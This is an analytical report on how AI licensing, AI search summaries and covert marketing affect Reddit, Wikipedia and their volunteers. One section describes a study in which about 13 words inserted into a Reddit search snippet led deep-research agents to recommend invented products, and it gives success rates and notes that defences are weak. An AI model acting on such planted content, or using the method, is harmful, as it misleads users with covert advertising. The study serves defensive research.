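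Reddit's figures for its own site-wide system, which runs alongside the volunteers, raise the same issue. In July the company reported that it was taking over 200% more action against hateful and violent posts, with over 40% fewer false positives. If the second figure means that the share of wrongful removals fell by 40%, the number of them still rose:

3 × 0.6 = 1.8

The announcement could mean either that wrongful removals rose by 80% or that they fell by 40%, which would be a large improvement.

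Under its 2024 agreement with OpenAI, Reddit can use OpenAI's models to build AI moderation tools. These tools are one of the few ways a data licensing deal might give something back to moderators. Whether moderators see the tools as a benefit will depend a good deal on whether they can still easily overrule the software and keep their old rules if those work better.

### The trouble with Google

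Google pays Reddit for content and also sends it readers. By 2026 these two roles were in conflict, because Google's AI summaries give people less reason to click through. The Pew Research Center compared searches by 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without. Because Pew did not assign the summaries at random, they may not explain the whole gap. Google shows them more often when people search with a question, and people might click less on the results of those searches anyway.

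Reddit told shareholders in October that visits from search had fallen "meaningfully" in the third quarter and were still falling. If this continued, daily users could drop by a low double-digit percentage from 130 million before the end of the year. The loss of search visits was already affecting the American audience. Weekly users in the United States declined in the third quarter even as revenue rose by more than half (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit looks to move toward a logged-in experience*).

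News publishers have also lost traffic, though the size of the loss varies widely. Quartz reports that in the year to June 2026, visits from Google fell by about 23% at Politico and 25% at CNN, nearly 50% at USA Today and more than 85% at Business Insider. AI summaries alone are unlikely to explain such a wide range, so changes in how Google ranks each site probably matter too. Google maintains that its AI features send plenty of traffic to sites across the web.

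Reddit's managers began to doubt the bargain, possibly because the company could lose more in advertising than the $60 million Google pays for its licence. About 77 million people a day read the website without logging in. They account for less than 20% of its income from users, or at most $169 million of the third quarter's advertising revenue. If daily users fell by 12%, and everyone who left was a logged-out reader, Reddit would lose about 16 million of them, a fifth of the group. As a rough estimate, a proportional fall in advertising revenue would be up to $34 million a quarter, or about $135 million a year.

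The actual loss would probably be smaller, because someone who arrives from a search, reads one answer and leaves sees fewer ads than the average visitor. But Reddit could still lose more ad revenue than Google pays in fees if Google kept even a fairly small share of the visitors it would otherwise send.

By July, Reddit had discussed ending Google's access for AI training, the Journal reported. The agreement was due to expire soon, and the companies were discussing a renewal. On the earnings call later that month, Huffman complained that "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit" (Bell, 2026, *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews*). In September, Reddit started testing an Ask tab in its own search that gives users answers summarised from its discussions. A summary on Reddit keeps the reader close to the original thread and to Reddit's ads. The difference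 is smaller for contributors, because a reader who stops at either summary doesn't vote or reply.

Ending the deal would not necessarily bring readers back to Reddit, because Google was already using Reddit's public pages before the deal was signed. Reddit has little to withhold as long as most of its pages are public. It could block Google's crawler completely, but it would then also lose the visitors it still gets from search.

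### A mostly logged-in site

On October 29, 2026, Reddit announced that it would become a primarily logged-in site. Downes had guessed at the start of the month that Reddit would limit its website after ending the feeds, since scrapers read web pages too.

The change is less absolute than some headlines suggested, including *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026). Reddit planned to start with tests outside the United States before the end of the year and expand gradually. People without an account will still see the homepage and any post they reach through a link from a search engine or a friend. Reddit hadn't decided what else they could read. Users don't have to give their real names, and the app is getting an incognito mode that lets them read, but not comment, without leaving a trace on their accounts.

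Huffman said he had resisted the idea for a long time because he believed in the open internet. Users objected loudly as well. The commercial case is strong, though. Chief operating officer Jen Wong told Fischer that logged-in users are about five times as engaged as logged-out ones. Suppose that every logged-out reader who met a login screen either signed up or left for good. If those who signed up became as active as existing members, Reddit would break even on engagement when one reader in five did so:

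0.2 × 5 = 1

In practice, people who sign up reluctantly to read one thread won't be as active as people who joined because they wanted to, so Reddit would need a higher share of visitors to sign up. But it won't lose everyone who refuses, because many will still arrive through links. Huffman said Reddit would track how many people sign up.

The login screen could help or hurt Reddit's communities. Logged-out readers can't vote, so if the screen gets more of them to log in and vote, contributors will get more of the encouragement that kept some newcomers active in the Stack Overflow experiment. But if it mostly sends readers back to a chatbot, contributors will lose part of their audience, including people who would have joined after reading for a few months. Reddit should be able to learn some of this from its own tests if it counts posts and replies as well as sign-ups.

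Requiring a login also helps Reddit legally, because anyone who creates an account accepts the user agreement, including its ban on scraping. That makes it harder for a scraper to argue that it never agreed to the terms.

### Suing the companies that don't pay

Reddit sued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in June 2025. It alleged that Anthropic had trained on Reddit posts without a licence and that its bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after the company said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputed the claims. Reddit sued for breach of its user agreement, unjust enrichment and interference with its servers. It did not sue for copyright infringement, which would have been difficult because users give it only a non-exclusive licence to their posts.

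In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and three companies that it accused of collecting its posts indirectly, from Google's results pages. One of the three was SerpApi, which sells such data. To show this was happening, Reddit created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and it said the contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. Perplexity denied wrongdoing. Reddit's main legal argument was that the scrapers had bypassed Google's technical defences, which American copyright law forbids in some circumstances even when the person suing doesn't own the work.

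Ending the feeds and adding a login screen would not stop this kind of copying, because Reddit still wants people to find its posts through search, and Google has to read a post before it can list it.

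## Reddit: posts written to influence AI answers

A mattress company has a good reason to praise its own brand in Reddit comments if chatbots draw on them. An old thread about mattresses may get a few dozen readers a month, but if a chatbot retrieves it whenever somebody asks which mattress to buy, a comment in it can influence thousands of people who never open Reddit. Those people won't see that the account praising the brand has never written about anything else.

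Firms now sell Reddit posts written to influence AI answers. eMarketer's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* describes one agency that charges from $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 mentions of a brand, or $25 to $71 each. Reddit earns at most about 0.6 cents a year from licensing an average comment, so a brand pays at least 4,000 times that amount for each mention.

Marketers call the wider practice generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older business of getting websites to rank well in search results. The older business depended heavily on links, which moderators could spot. According to The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?*, some marketers now think a chatbot only needs to find the brand's name, and a comment that just mentions a name looks much more like ordinary conversation.

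### Fast effects and slow ones

A planted comment can affect AI answers through retrieval as soon as a search engine indexes it. The effect ends when a moderator deletes the comment and the search engine removes it from its index, or when the AI company changes which sites its system uses.

Influencing answers through training takes much longer than through retrieval. A developer has to collect the comment, keep it after filtering and release a new model, which can take months. The comment is then one of billions of items, so it probably has little influence unless many others repeat the claim, and the marketer can't easily tell whether it worked. Once a model has learned from the comment, though, deleting it from Reddit no longer helps. A company paying by the month will still mostly be interested in retrieval.

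The most famous bad answer based on Reddit probably came from retrieval too. In 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) presents this as a consequence of Reddit's prominence in training data. But *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) says the feature had surfaced an 11-year-old Reddit joke. If so, Google could fix the answer by ignoring that page, without retraining a model. The joke also can't have been written to influence AI search summaries, because they didn't exist when it was posted.

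In October 2024, Londoners on Reddit posted glowing reviews of Angus Steakhouse, a chain known for serving tourists, hoping that search engines and chatbots would send visitors there instead of to the locals' favourite places. Pranks like this are harder to detect than marketing because the people posting have ordinary accounts and nothing to sell.

### Thirteen words in a search result

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech measured how little text it takes to influence an AI answer. They tested three open-source deep-research agents, programs that answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with sources. They gave the agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription or finding a good brunch. Sites where anyone can post supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of those pages were on Reddit. The agents kept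 retrieving the same few pages, even when the questions were worded differently.

An attacker therefore doesn't need to guess what people will ask. The researchers picked the community page each agent retrieved most often on a topic. They intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to that page's snippet, the short extract a search engine shows. They posted nothing on the real web.

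| Agent | Retrieved the altered page | Named the invented product, when it had retrieved the page | Named it, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the other two multiplied together. The success rate of 38% to 51% in the study's abstract counts only the runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page. Across all runs, the rate was 22% to 37%, which is still a lot for one sentence. If people asked an agent like Co-STORM 20,000 such questions a month, about 6,000 of the reports would name the product.

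Some fake companies and products were easier to promote than others. When the agents had retrieved the altered page, Co-STORM and STORM named a fake roadside-assistance company in at least two-thirds of their reports, while no agent named a fake cryptocurrency in more than 30%. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

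A real attacker would face obstacles that the experiment left out. Moderators might delete the comment, or other users might vote it down, before an agent found it. The agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old by 2026, and the researchers chose topics on which people tend to rely on forums. They could not test commercial products without posting fake advice publicly, but they counted the sources those products cite. Sites with user-written content received 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent, which cited three such pages in 176 reports.

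The attack is hard to defend against. A filter for strange text would remove genuine comments instead of planted ones, because the planted sentences were more fluent than what people write on Reddit. Blocking all community sites works, and lowered Co-STORM's average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. But Zhang and colleagues doubt that the score captures the loss of first-hand experience, the main reason to consult Reddit.

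### Catching the marketers

In one of The Verge's examples, a user of r/SkincareAddiction recommended a spray from Honeydew Labs and mentioned the concentration of its active ingredient. The same account had praised the spray in several other threads, including some about unrelated products. Nobody has established who ran the account, and the company did not respond to The Verge. A moderator took action against the account and set a filter to hold back any post that mentions the brand.

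Moderators rely mainly on filters of this kind. On r/loseit, a weight-loss forum, moderators keep a list of brands they suspect of advertising secretly and automatically remove posts that name them. One moderator says that marketers give themselves away by using exact product names and always being positive, while ordinary people often don't say, for example, which smartwatch they bought.

The filters also catch posts from customers who genuinely like a product. Maya Adivi, who moderates r/SkincareAddiction, told The Verge that she has become more suspicious of small brands, though she would like to see more of them. Her forum used to turn little-known products into cult favourites, and she wonders whether that could still happen.

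Koebler (2026) reports in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and longevity, stopped accepting new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy and moved both subjects into weekly threads. They blamed vendors trying to get into AI answers, a surge of interest in peptides, and a flood of AI-written posts. One moderator worried that teenagers would buy unsafe compounds. As a result, members who had never advertised anything could no longer start posts about two of the forum's most popular subjects.

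RedRover, a company that Koebler describes, advertises "an army of agents publishing blog content & reddit posts". If its product works as advertised, it can produce posts far faster than volunteers can investigate them.

Moderators were struggling to recognise AI writing well before posting to influence AI answers became an industry. In the summer after ChatGPT's release, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 moderators of communities that restricted AI writing for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023). The moderators looked for signs of AI use in a post or an account's behaviour, which took a lot of time and often left them unsure. They also used detection software, but didn't trust it enough to base decisions on it alone. They were reluctant to accuse someone of using AI without good grounds. Clear rules helped, because many members followed them or reported posts that broke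 them.

*AI Rules?* (Lloyd and Naaman, 2024) examined over 300,000 subreddits and found that the number with rules about AI more than doubled in a year, though most still had none. These rules were least common in social support forums. Reddit itself has no general policy on AI-written content, according to Tech Brew, but it does ban spam.

By 2025, at least one Reddit moderator said that he and his friends couldn't promise that what they moderated came from people. He was one of 11 people interviewed for *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also surveyed 217 users of Reddit and similar sites. One moderator is thin evidence, but it is suggestive that a second had agreed to take part and then withdrew because he was leaving his community.

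Pang and colleagues also quote a contributor to Reddit and Stack Exchange who felt betrayed by licensing: "I create content, and they sold mine". The moderator was more relaxed, and joked that nobody would refuse to do more moderation for a small cut of the money. In the survey's open questions, 38 people asked for stricter controls on AI content, which would mean more unpaid work for moderators.

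### How much of Reddit do machines write?

Published estimates of AI-written text on Reddit are low, but they depend on detectors whose mistakes can be as common as AI-written text itself. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a detector and ran it on 982,440 Reddit comments. It flagged 1.31% of comments from January 2022, when hardly anyone was using AI to write them, and 2.45% from July 2024. It also wrongly flagged 1.70% of comments known to be written by humans.

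Most of the flagged comments were therefore probably written by people. If the detector caught every AI comment and wrongly flagged 1.70% of the rest, the true share in July 2024 was:

(0.0245 − 0.0170) / (1 − 0.0170) = 0.8%

Using the January 2022 rate as the detector's error rate gives 1.2%. Either way, about one comment in a hundred was AI-written, plus any that the detector missed. The same detector flagged 37% of articles on the blogging site Medium and 39% of answers on Quora by October 2024, with similar error rates on human text. Reddit clearly had much less AI writing than either site. Moderation may be part of the reason, though people also have less use for a chatbot when they just want to joke or argue.

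*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined long comments in 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024 and found that AI text was rare overall but reached 6% to 8% in a few communities in particular months. The study counted a comment only if its detector gave at least a 99% probability that a machine had written it. Lowering that threshold to 95% doubled the estimate. The highest figure, 8.5%, came from r/teenagers in February 2023. The detector had already flagged comments there before ChatGPT existed, many of them repetitive and without punctuation. La Cava and colleagues attribute these to earlier text generators, but teenagers could also have written them without AI.

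Readers' votes didn't filter out the suspected AI comments. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of these comments with those of other comments in 102 combinations of subreddit and month. They found a consistent difference in 26, and the suspected AI comments scored higher in 25 of those.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested detectors on AI text written to resemble Reddit's. It measured accuracy as the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The detector that La Cava and colleagues had used was 88% to 97% accurate on posts, depending on which model wrote the text. On comments, its accuracy was 79% for GPT-4o but only 55% to 66% for three other models. The comments La Cava and colleagues studied were longer, which makes detection easier, but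 their estimates may still miss a lot of AI text.

Ibrahim and Zaki tested whether AI-written posts were hiding a loss of human ones, but did not estimate the total share of AI-written posts. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posting in 26 advice communities rose by about 5% relative to 90 hobby communities, and they could rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. This agrees with Burtch and colleagues' findings on Reddit's programming forums. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the share of AI-written posts grew by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. Hiding the 8.3% fall in posting that another study had reported would have taken a difference of about 5 points, so AI-written posts probably did not hide a fall that large, though the margin of error is wide enough to allow it. Ibrahim and Zaki found no such difference in comments.

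For comparison, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24% of the web pages open to crawlers contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. None of the Reddit data go past November 2025, while most of the marketing cases journalists have described are from 2026.

None of these numbers measures covert marketing, because agencies also pay people to write comments, and many users ask a chatbot to tidy up a sincere question. Moderators who treat AI style as proof of bad faith will punish some of those users, and perhaps some who used no AI. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) found that a detector flagged 1.9% of posts by users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by Reddit users in general. The gap is small, and the detector is an old one that did poorly in Sun and colleagues' tests, but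 the finding is still a reason not to ban anyone based on a detector's result alone.

### Proving that someone is a person, or a company

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts on r/changemyview, a debate forum with strict and capable moderators. The comments included invented life stories. Willison wrote about the case when the moderators made it public, and was upset by the idea that a bot's fake anecdote might have changed his mind.

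Huffman responded in May 2025 that Reddit would need to know whether its users were human, but not what their names were, and would use outside services to check. In December 2025 the company began testing a badge for a small number of verified people and businesses.

Checking that users are human would stop some of the automated accounts, but not people whom agencies pay to praise products. A badge identifies only companies that are willing to be identified. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) reports that Sonos and Spotify already answer customers openly, and Reddit offers companies free tools that suggest how to join in.

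Badges work better when a community combines them with enforcement. The moderators of r/indieheads, a music forum, found four accounts in one week that they believed secretly belonged to record labels. They asked one label to stop, then set up their own verification scheme so that labels could take part under their own names. Dozens have signed up. Labels had reason to join because the forum is one of the few places left to promote independent music, and those that posted secretly risked being caught. But if a chatbot repeats a label's praise for its own band without saying who wrote it, the badge helps only the people who read the post on Reddit.

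Reddit is also using AI to find coordinated accounts. It told The Verge that it catches 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day and prevents 23 million views of spam. Those figures cover all kinds of spam and don't include what the system misses. Moderators can combine the system with their own judgment, since it can compare accounts across thousands of communities and they know how people in their own community normally talk.

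### Would it happen without the licences?

Marketers were manipulating Reddit before there were AI answers to influence. Several years ago, the moderators of r/indieheads caught a major label promoting its own artists. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* describes ReplyGuy, a service that automatically recommended its customers' products in Reddit conversations. The service was meant to influence Google's ordinary search results, because many people add "Reddit" to a search when they want an honest opinion.

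Google had made Reddit a much bigger target by changing its search ranking to favour forums. Reddit's readership then rose from 132 million in August 2023 to 346 million in April 2024, by CJR's figures. The rise began about six months before Google announced its licence. Google might rank a licensing partner more favourably, and CJR links the deals to Reddit's prominence, but Google told The Verge that Reddit gets "no special preference" in its rankings.

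AI companies with a Reddit licence don't consistently cite Reddit more than those without one, which suggests that licences don't drive the citations. CJR cites figures from Profound, a marketing analytics firm, showing that from August 2024 to June 2025 Reddit was the most cited site in Google's AI Overviews and in Perplexity, and the second most cited in ChatGPT. Google and OpenAI had licences, but Perplexity did not. The agents in the Cornell experiment had no licence either, and a search snippet was enough to mislead them. OpenAI's research agent hardly cited community sites, even though OpenAI has a licence.

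A site's citations can also fall sharply while its licence stays in place. Reddit's share of the sources in ChatGPT's searches fell from 3.83% to an average of 0.52% in mid-August 2026, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). The numbers come from Promptwatch, another marketing firm, which warned that a fault in its data collection could explain part of the drop. But Willison noted that ChatGPT had changed how it searches at about the same time. Axios reported no change to OpenAI's agreement with Reddit. Anyone who had paid for comments to influence ChatGPT that month probably lost most of the benefit.

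The incentive also exists outside Reddit. A marketing executive quoted by the Medill Spiegel Research Center recommends getting a brand into the top five Google results and into two or three "best of" lists, which can be on any website. Wikipedia's editors also deal with promotional writing.

Marketers want to be quoted in AI answers, and an AI system can quote any page that it or a search engine can read. Licensing is therefore not the main cause of these posts. Licences would matter much more if Reddit managed to block everyone who hadn't paid, because posts could then reach AI answers only through the companies that had.

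A licence can still change how well the manipulation works. It gives the buyer whole threads, where other people's replies surround the planted comment. When Zhang and colleagues altered full threads, the agents named the invented product in 18–31% of all runs, compared with 33–46% when they altered snippets, with three pages targeted in both cases. Part of the difference arose because the agents retrieved the pages at different rates. However, a live feed can deliver a comment before moderators have had time to review it.

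Future contracts could tie licensing fees more closely to citations. CJR reports that Reddit's executives have floated a price that would rise as the site became more important to AI answers. Reddit would then lose licensing income whenever an AI company stopped trusting its threads, as OpenAI may have done with ChatGPT in August. That would give Reddit a stronger reason to remove covert marketing, and perhaps to pay for some of the work that moderators now do unpaid.

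## Wikipedia: paid access to free content, fewer readers and the volunteer editors

Anyone may copy all of Wikipedia for free, yet Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for access to it. Like Stack Overflow's answers, its text carries a CC BY-SA licence, and the volunteers who wrote it keep the copyright. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, can't sell exclusive access to the text, so it charges for delivering it. The foundation keeps the free copies online and doesn't ask people who download them to promise not to train a model.

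### What Wikimedia Enterprise sells

The Foundation launched its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The service's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) lists three main products. One returns the latest version of a single article on request, another supplies a whole language edition as a file refreshed hourly, and the third streams edits as volunteers make them.

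A company could build much of this from the free data, but Wikipedia's pages are awkward for software to read, especially the tables and footnotes. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Enterprise financial report*, the service now delivers tables and footnotes in structured form. It also scores how badly an article needs references and how unreliable its existing references are. Lane Becker, the Foundation's senior director of earned revenue, told The Verge that the service takes feature requests and offers a version of Wikipedia "tuned" for commercial use.

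Speed matters more for retrieval than for training. When the Vatican announced the election of Pope Leo XIV on May 8, 2025, editors kept changing his article as large numbers of people read it. A chatbot answering questions about the new pope needed an up-to-the-minute version, whereas a developer assembling a training corpus can usually wait for the next free copy. The Foundation advertises Enterprise for both purposes, but developers have more reason to pay for it for retrieval.

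Google became one of the first customers in 2022, the Associated Press (2026) reports. On January 15, 2026, Wikipedia's 25th birthday, the Wikimedia Foundation also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners. Amazon and Meta were existing partners, and the other three had joined during the previous year, according to AfroTech's (2026) summary of the press release. Later in 2026 the Foundation added Firecrawl, a company that sells web-crawling tools to AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't among the partners named in January, but customers may choose to stay anonymous, so they may be paying too.

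### A small income beside the donations

In the year to June 2025, Enterprise made its first full-year profit:

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.4m | $8.3m |
| Expenses | $3.8m | $4.4m |
| Result after tax | −$0.4m | $3.9m |

Enterprise revenue was 4.0% of the Foundation's total, which implies a total of about $207 million. Most of the rest came from about 8 million donors. Enterprise had 13 customers on its paid tier at the end of that year, an average of about $640,000 per customer, though the 13 include companies on a trial and some that pay in kind.

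Google alone reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year, about seven times what all of Wikimedia Enterprise's customers paid. The gap is probably due in large part to Wikipedia's licence, which lets anyone reuse the content for free. A customer that finds Enterprise too expensive can go back to the free copy, so the Wikimedia Foundation can't charge much more than the service saves that customer in engineering costs.

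These accounts stop before the January 2026 announcement and leave out any contract signed after June 2025, so the current figure is probably higher. The Foundation has limited how far it can grow. Under a policy that it formalised in May 2025, Enterprise may supply no more than 30% of total revenue. If income from other sources stayed at about $199 million, the limit would be:

0.30 / 0.70 × $199 million = $85 million

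That is roughly ten times the 2024–25 figure.

### What the crawlers cost

The Foundation justifies charging mainly by citing the load on its servers. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported that demand had risen sharply since the start of 2024, especially for the 144 million files on Wikimedia Commons, the Foundation's library of free pictures and videos. The bandwidth used to download such files had grown by 50%. They blamed the growth largely on programs that collect pictures for AI models (quoted in Pixel Envy's *How Crawlers Impact the Operations of the Wikimedia Projects*).

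A crawler costs more to serve than a reader does. Most people read popular articles, and Wikipedia keeps ready-made copies of those in caches, which can answer a request cheaply. Crawlers work through everything, including pages nobody has opened for months, and the main data centres have to produce those pages afresh. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of slides by its engineers, attributes 35% of page views to bots but 65% of the most expensive traffic. If the expensive traffic consisted only of page views, a bot's view would be over three times as likely as a person's to be an expensive one:

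(65 / 35) / (35 / 65) = 3.4

The real ratio may differ, because bots also use routes other than ordinary pages.

Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales makes a fairness argument, telling the Associated Press that donors are "not donating in order to subsidize these huge AI companies". He is still happy for models to train on Wikipedia and wants to work with AI companies.

It is less clear that the contracts reduce the load. The Foundation's financial report says they have helped, but doesn't say by how much. Crawling surged while Enterprise's revenue more than doubled, though it might have grown even more without the contracts. The three products deliver mainly articles, while much of the extra bandwidth went on pictures, and a company that hasn't signed has no reason to change what its crawlers do.

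The Foundation has also begun to restrict access. *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (The New York Times, July 2026) reported that the Foundation was throttling certain scrapers, limiting how fast they can fetch pages. This restriction is much narrower than Reddit's. It should not affect ordinary readers or volunteers' small scripts, but slowing the heaviest users also gives them a reason to become customers.

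### The charge of enclosure

In the strongest published criticism, *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) of Tallinn University of Technology say the deals look "uncomfortably close to enclosure", the process by which landowners fenced off fields that villagers had shared. Volunteers pooled their work on the understanding that nobody could capture it. AI companies now turn it into private models, and a contributor can't agree to public uses while refusing corporate ones. If Wikipedia comes to depend on a few of these companies, those companies can influence it by threatening to leave.

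Khattar and Kostakis would like a levy on all high-volume AI use, but they object to secret terms agreed with a handful of buyers without any real oversight by the community. They propose reserving the money for small language editions, community governance and support for contributors, and capping the share of the budget that comes from any one client or industry.

The comparison with fenced fields doesn't fit very well, since anyone can still download the encyclopedia and paying customers gain no power to stop them. Dependence on those customers isn't a serious danger either at 4% of revenue, because losing all of them would cost the Foundation less than $4 million in profit. It would be a danger at 30%. The existing limit applies to Enterprise revenue as a whole, so one company could in principle supply nearly all of that revenue.

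The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer because, according to TechInformed, the Foundation did not disclose prices or commercial terms when it named its partners. The Foundation tells its board about large or unusual agreements in advance and reviews paying customers for human rights risks, but editors can't judge from this whether Meta got a low price.

Khattar and Kostakis also get the order of events wrong. They say the Foundation began pursuing deals only after the bandwidth crisis and after Wales publicly asked AI companies to pay in November 2025. Google had been a customer for three years by then. Enterprise began as a service for search engines and other large users of Wikipedia's text, so the Foundation had already made its argument for charging before the crawlers strengthened it.

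The Foundation partly agrees with its critics about the loss of credit. On October 29, 2026, it asked the judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft to accept a brief supporting neither side. Under the proposed compromise, which Wright (2026) describes in *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion*, developers may train on freely available pages, but a chatbot that reproduces text in its answers can't rely on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Rijo (2026) explains in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* that such a chatbot would have to follow the licence of the page it copies, which for Wikipedia is CC BY-SA.

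If the court took this view, the volunteers would gain a right to credit that doesn't depend on any contract. The Foundation would also be conceding that it can't sell permission to train on the content. That would do it little harm, since it has always sold delivery of the content.

### How the volunteers took it

Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Foundation's board who has edited for twenty years, wrote a long response. Henner posted it on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers discuss how the projects are run, and The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reprinted it for the anniversary. Henner wants more revenue from companies that use Wikipedia at scale, and complains that editors no longer share in the benefits of a wider audience: AI systems and search engines carry the articles to more people than ever, "and our editors don't feel it".

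Henner had used Claude to help write the essay. The Signpost's editor disclosed this in a notice at the top and suggested that readers who found it offensive or disturbing might wish to avoid the piece. The joke depends on many people in the community actually finding it offensive. Many editors seem to object to AI-written text on Wikipedia much more than to Google's money.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors can organise when they are angry. In 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation dissolved a team of developers who built tools that volunteers had asked for. Several of the developers had allegedly been trying to form a union. *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might*, a newsletter from the public relations firm Beutler Ink, reports that more than 1,000 editors signed a pledge of solidarity and that many suggested a strike. The Foundation denied retaliating. The dispute was about jobs, the union and the lost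 tools, and Beutler Ink does not list the AI contracts among the grievances.

Wikipedia's editors will probably react less strongly to licensing deals than Stack Overflow's contributors, because they accepted commercial reuse when they started and the money goes to a non-profit that keeps the site free of advertising.

A modest response would also be nearly impossible to detect because the contracts cover everyone's work, as on Reddit and Stack Overflow. The timing is also hard to interpret, because Amazon and Meta were already customers when the public found out. An editor who stopped in January 2026 might have been reacting to the news, but that is very unlikely for anyone who stopped in 2025.

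### The paradox of reuse

Years before ChatGPT, Dario Taraborelli, a former head of research at the Foundation, described a different danger, which he called the paradox of reuse. The more useful Wikipedia's text becomes to other services, the less reason people have to visit Wikipedia, which relies on visitors to keep the text useful. Henner describes three ways Wikipedia depends on them. Readers see the appeals for donations. A few of them notice a mistake, click "edit" and become contributors. And existing editors can see from the number of readers that their work matters.

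If all three weaken, the articles get worse, and so do the services that copy them. The Wikimedia Foundation accepted part of this reasoning in its 2026–27 plan, where it favours reuse that "drives value back to Wikipedia, not just traffic away".

Good evidence for the first step existed before chatbots. For *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google* (2017), McMahon, Johnson and Hecht secretly removed Wikipedia's content from some people's Google results. Google became worse without it, and people clicked on fewer results. The researchers also found that Google was a vital source of readers for Wikipedia, but that showing Wikipedia's text directly on the results page significantly reduced visits. So reuse can send people to Wikipedia or keep them away, depending on how much of the answer they see before they click.

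### How far have page views fallen?

In October 2025 the Foundation announced that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% compared with the same months of 2024. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* explains that a surge of visits from Brazil in May had come from bots designed to look like people. The human audience had seemed steady until the Foundation improved its bot detection.

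The correction makes the 8% fall less certain because the chart that Computing reproduces has revised counts only from April 2025. If disguised bots were already being counted as readers in 2024, the earlier total is too high and the true fall was smaller. Bots are common enough for this to matter. The Pew Research Center counts more than 88 billion views by crawlers and other software in 2025. In a January 2026 update cited by TechInformed, the Foundation again put the annual fall at about 8%.

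Henner traces a longer decline, from 194 billion views in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025, a fall of 9% while the number of internet users grew by 83%. Put beside the Foundation's figure, those totals suggest something rather different. If views really fell by 8% in the last of those years, the total for 2024 must have been:

177 billion / 0.92 = 192 billion

This is almost the same as in 2016. Views rose and fell in between, with a spike during the pandemic, but nearly all the net loss would have come in a single year. Wikipedia had long been failing to attract new internet users, but it began losing existing readers only recently.

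The Foundation attributes the fall in Wikipedia's traffic to search engines that answer questions with AI and to younger people looking for information on social video, according to ETCentric's *AI Search and Social Video Have Impact on Wikipedia Traffic* (2025). Henner thinks the change in habits matters more and calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". But a slow shift to video would not by itself cause a sudden fall after eight flat years.

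A technical fault may have contributed. Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe (2025), in *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue*, report that in about May 2024 Google stopped linking directly to Wikipedia's separate mobile pages. Phone users who arrived from Google then had to wait for a redirect, and nobody noticed for over a year. Removing the redirect made mobile pages respond 20% faster. The delay can explain only a little of the 8%, because from June onwards it affected both years in the comparison. But search faults can have a large effect on traffic. On Commons, a related fault had removed 20 million pages from Google's index, and visits from Google doubled in the eleven weeks after engineers fixed it.

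### Before and after ChatGPT

In an early study, *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024), Reeves, Yin and Simperl compared page views, visitors, edits and editors in twelve language editions before and after ChatGPT's release. They also used a regression across all twelve to identify longer trends. None of the four measures fell. Views and visitors rose, although they rose less in languages whose speakers could use ChatGPT than in languages whose speakers could not.

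That difference is only weak evidence that ChatGPT held back growth, because the two groups of languages also differ in other ways. Internet access was probably still spreading faster in many of the places without ChatGPT, and that alone would have brought their editions more new readers.

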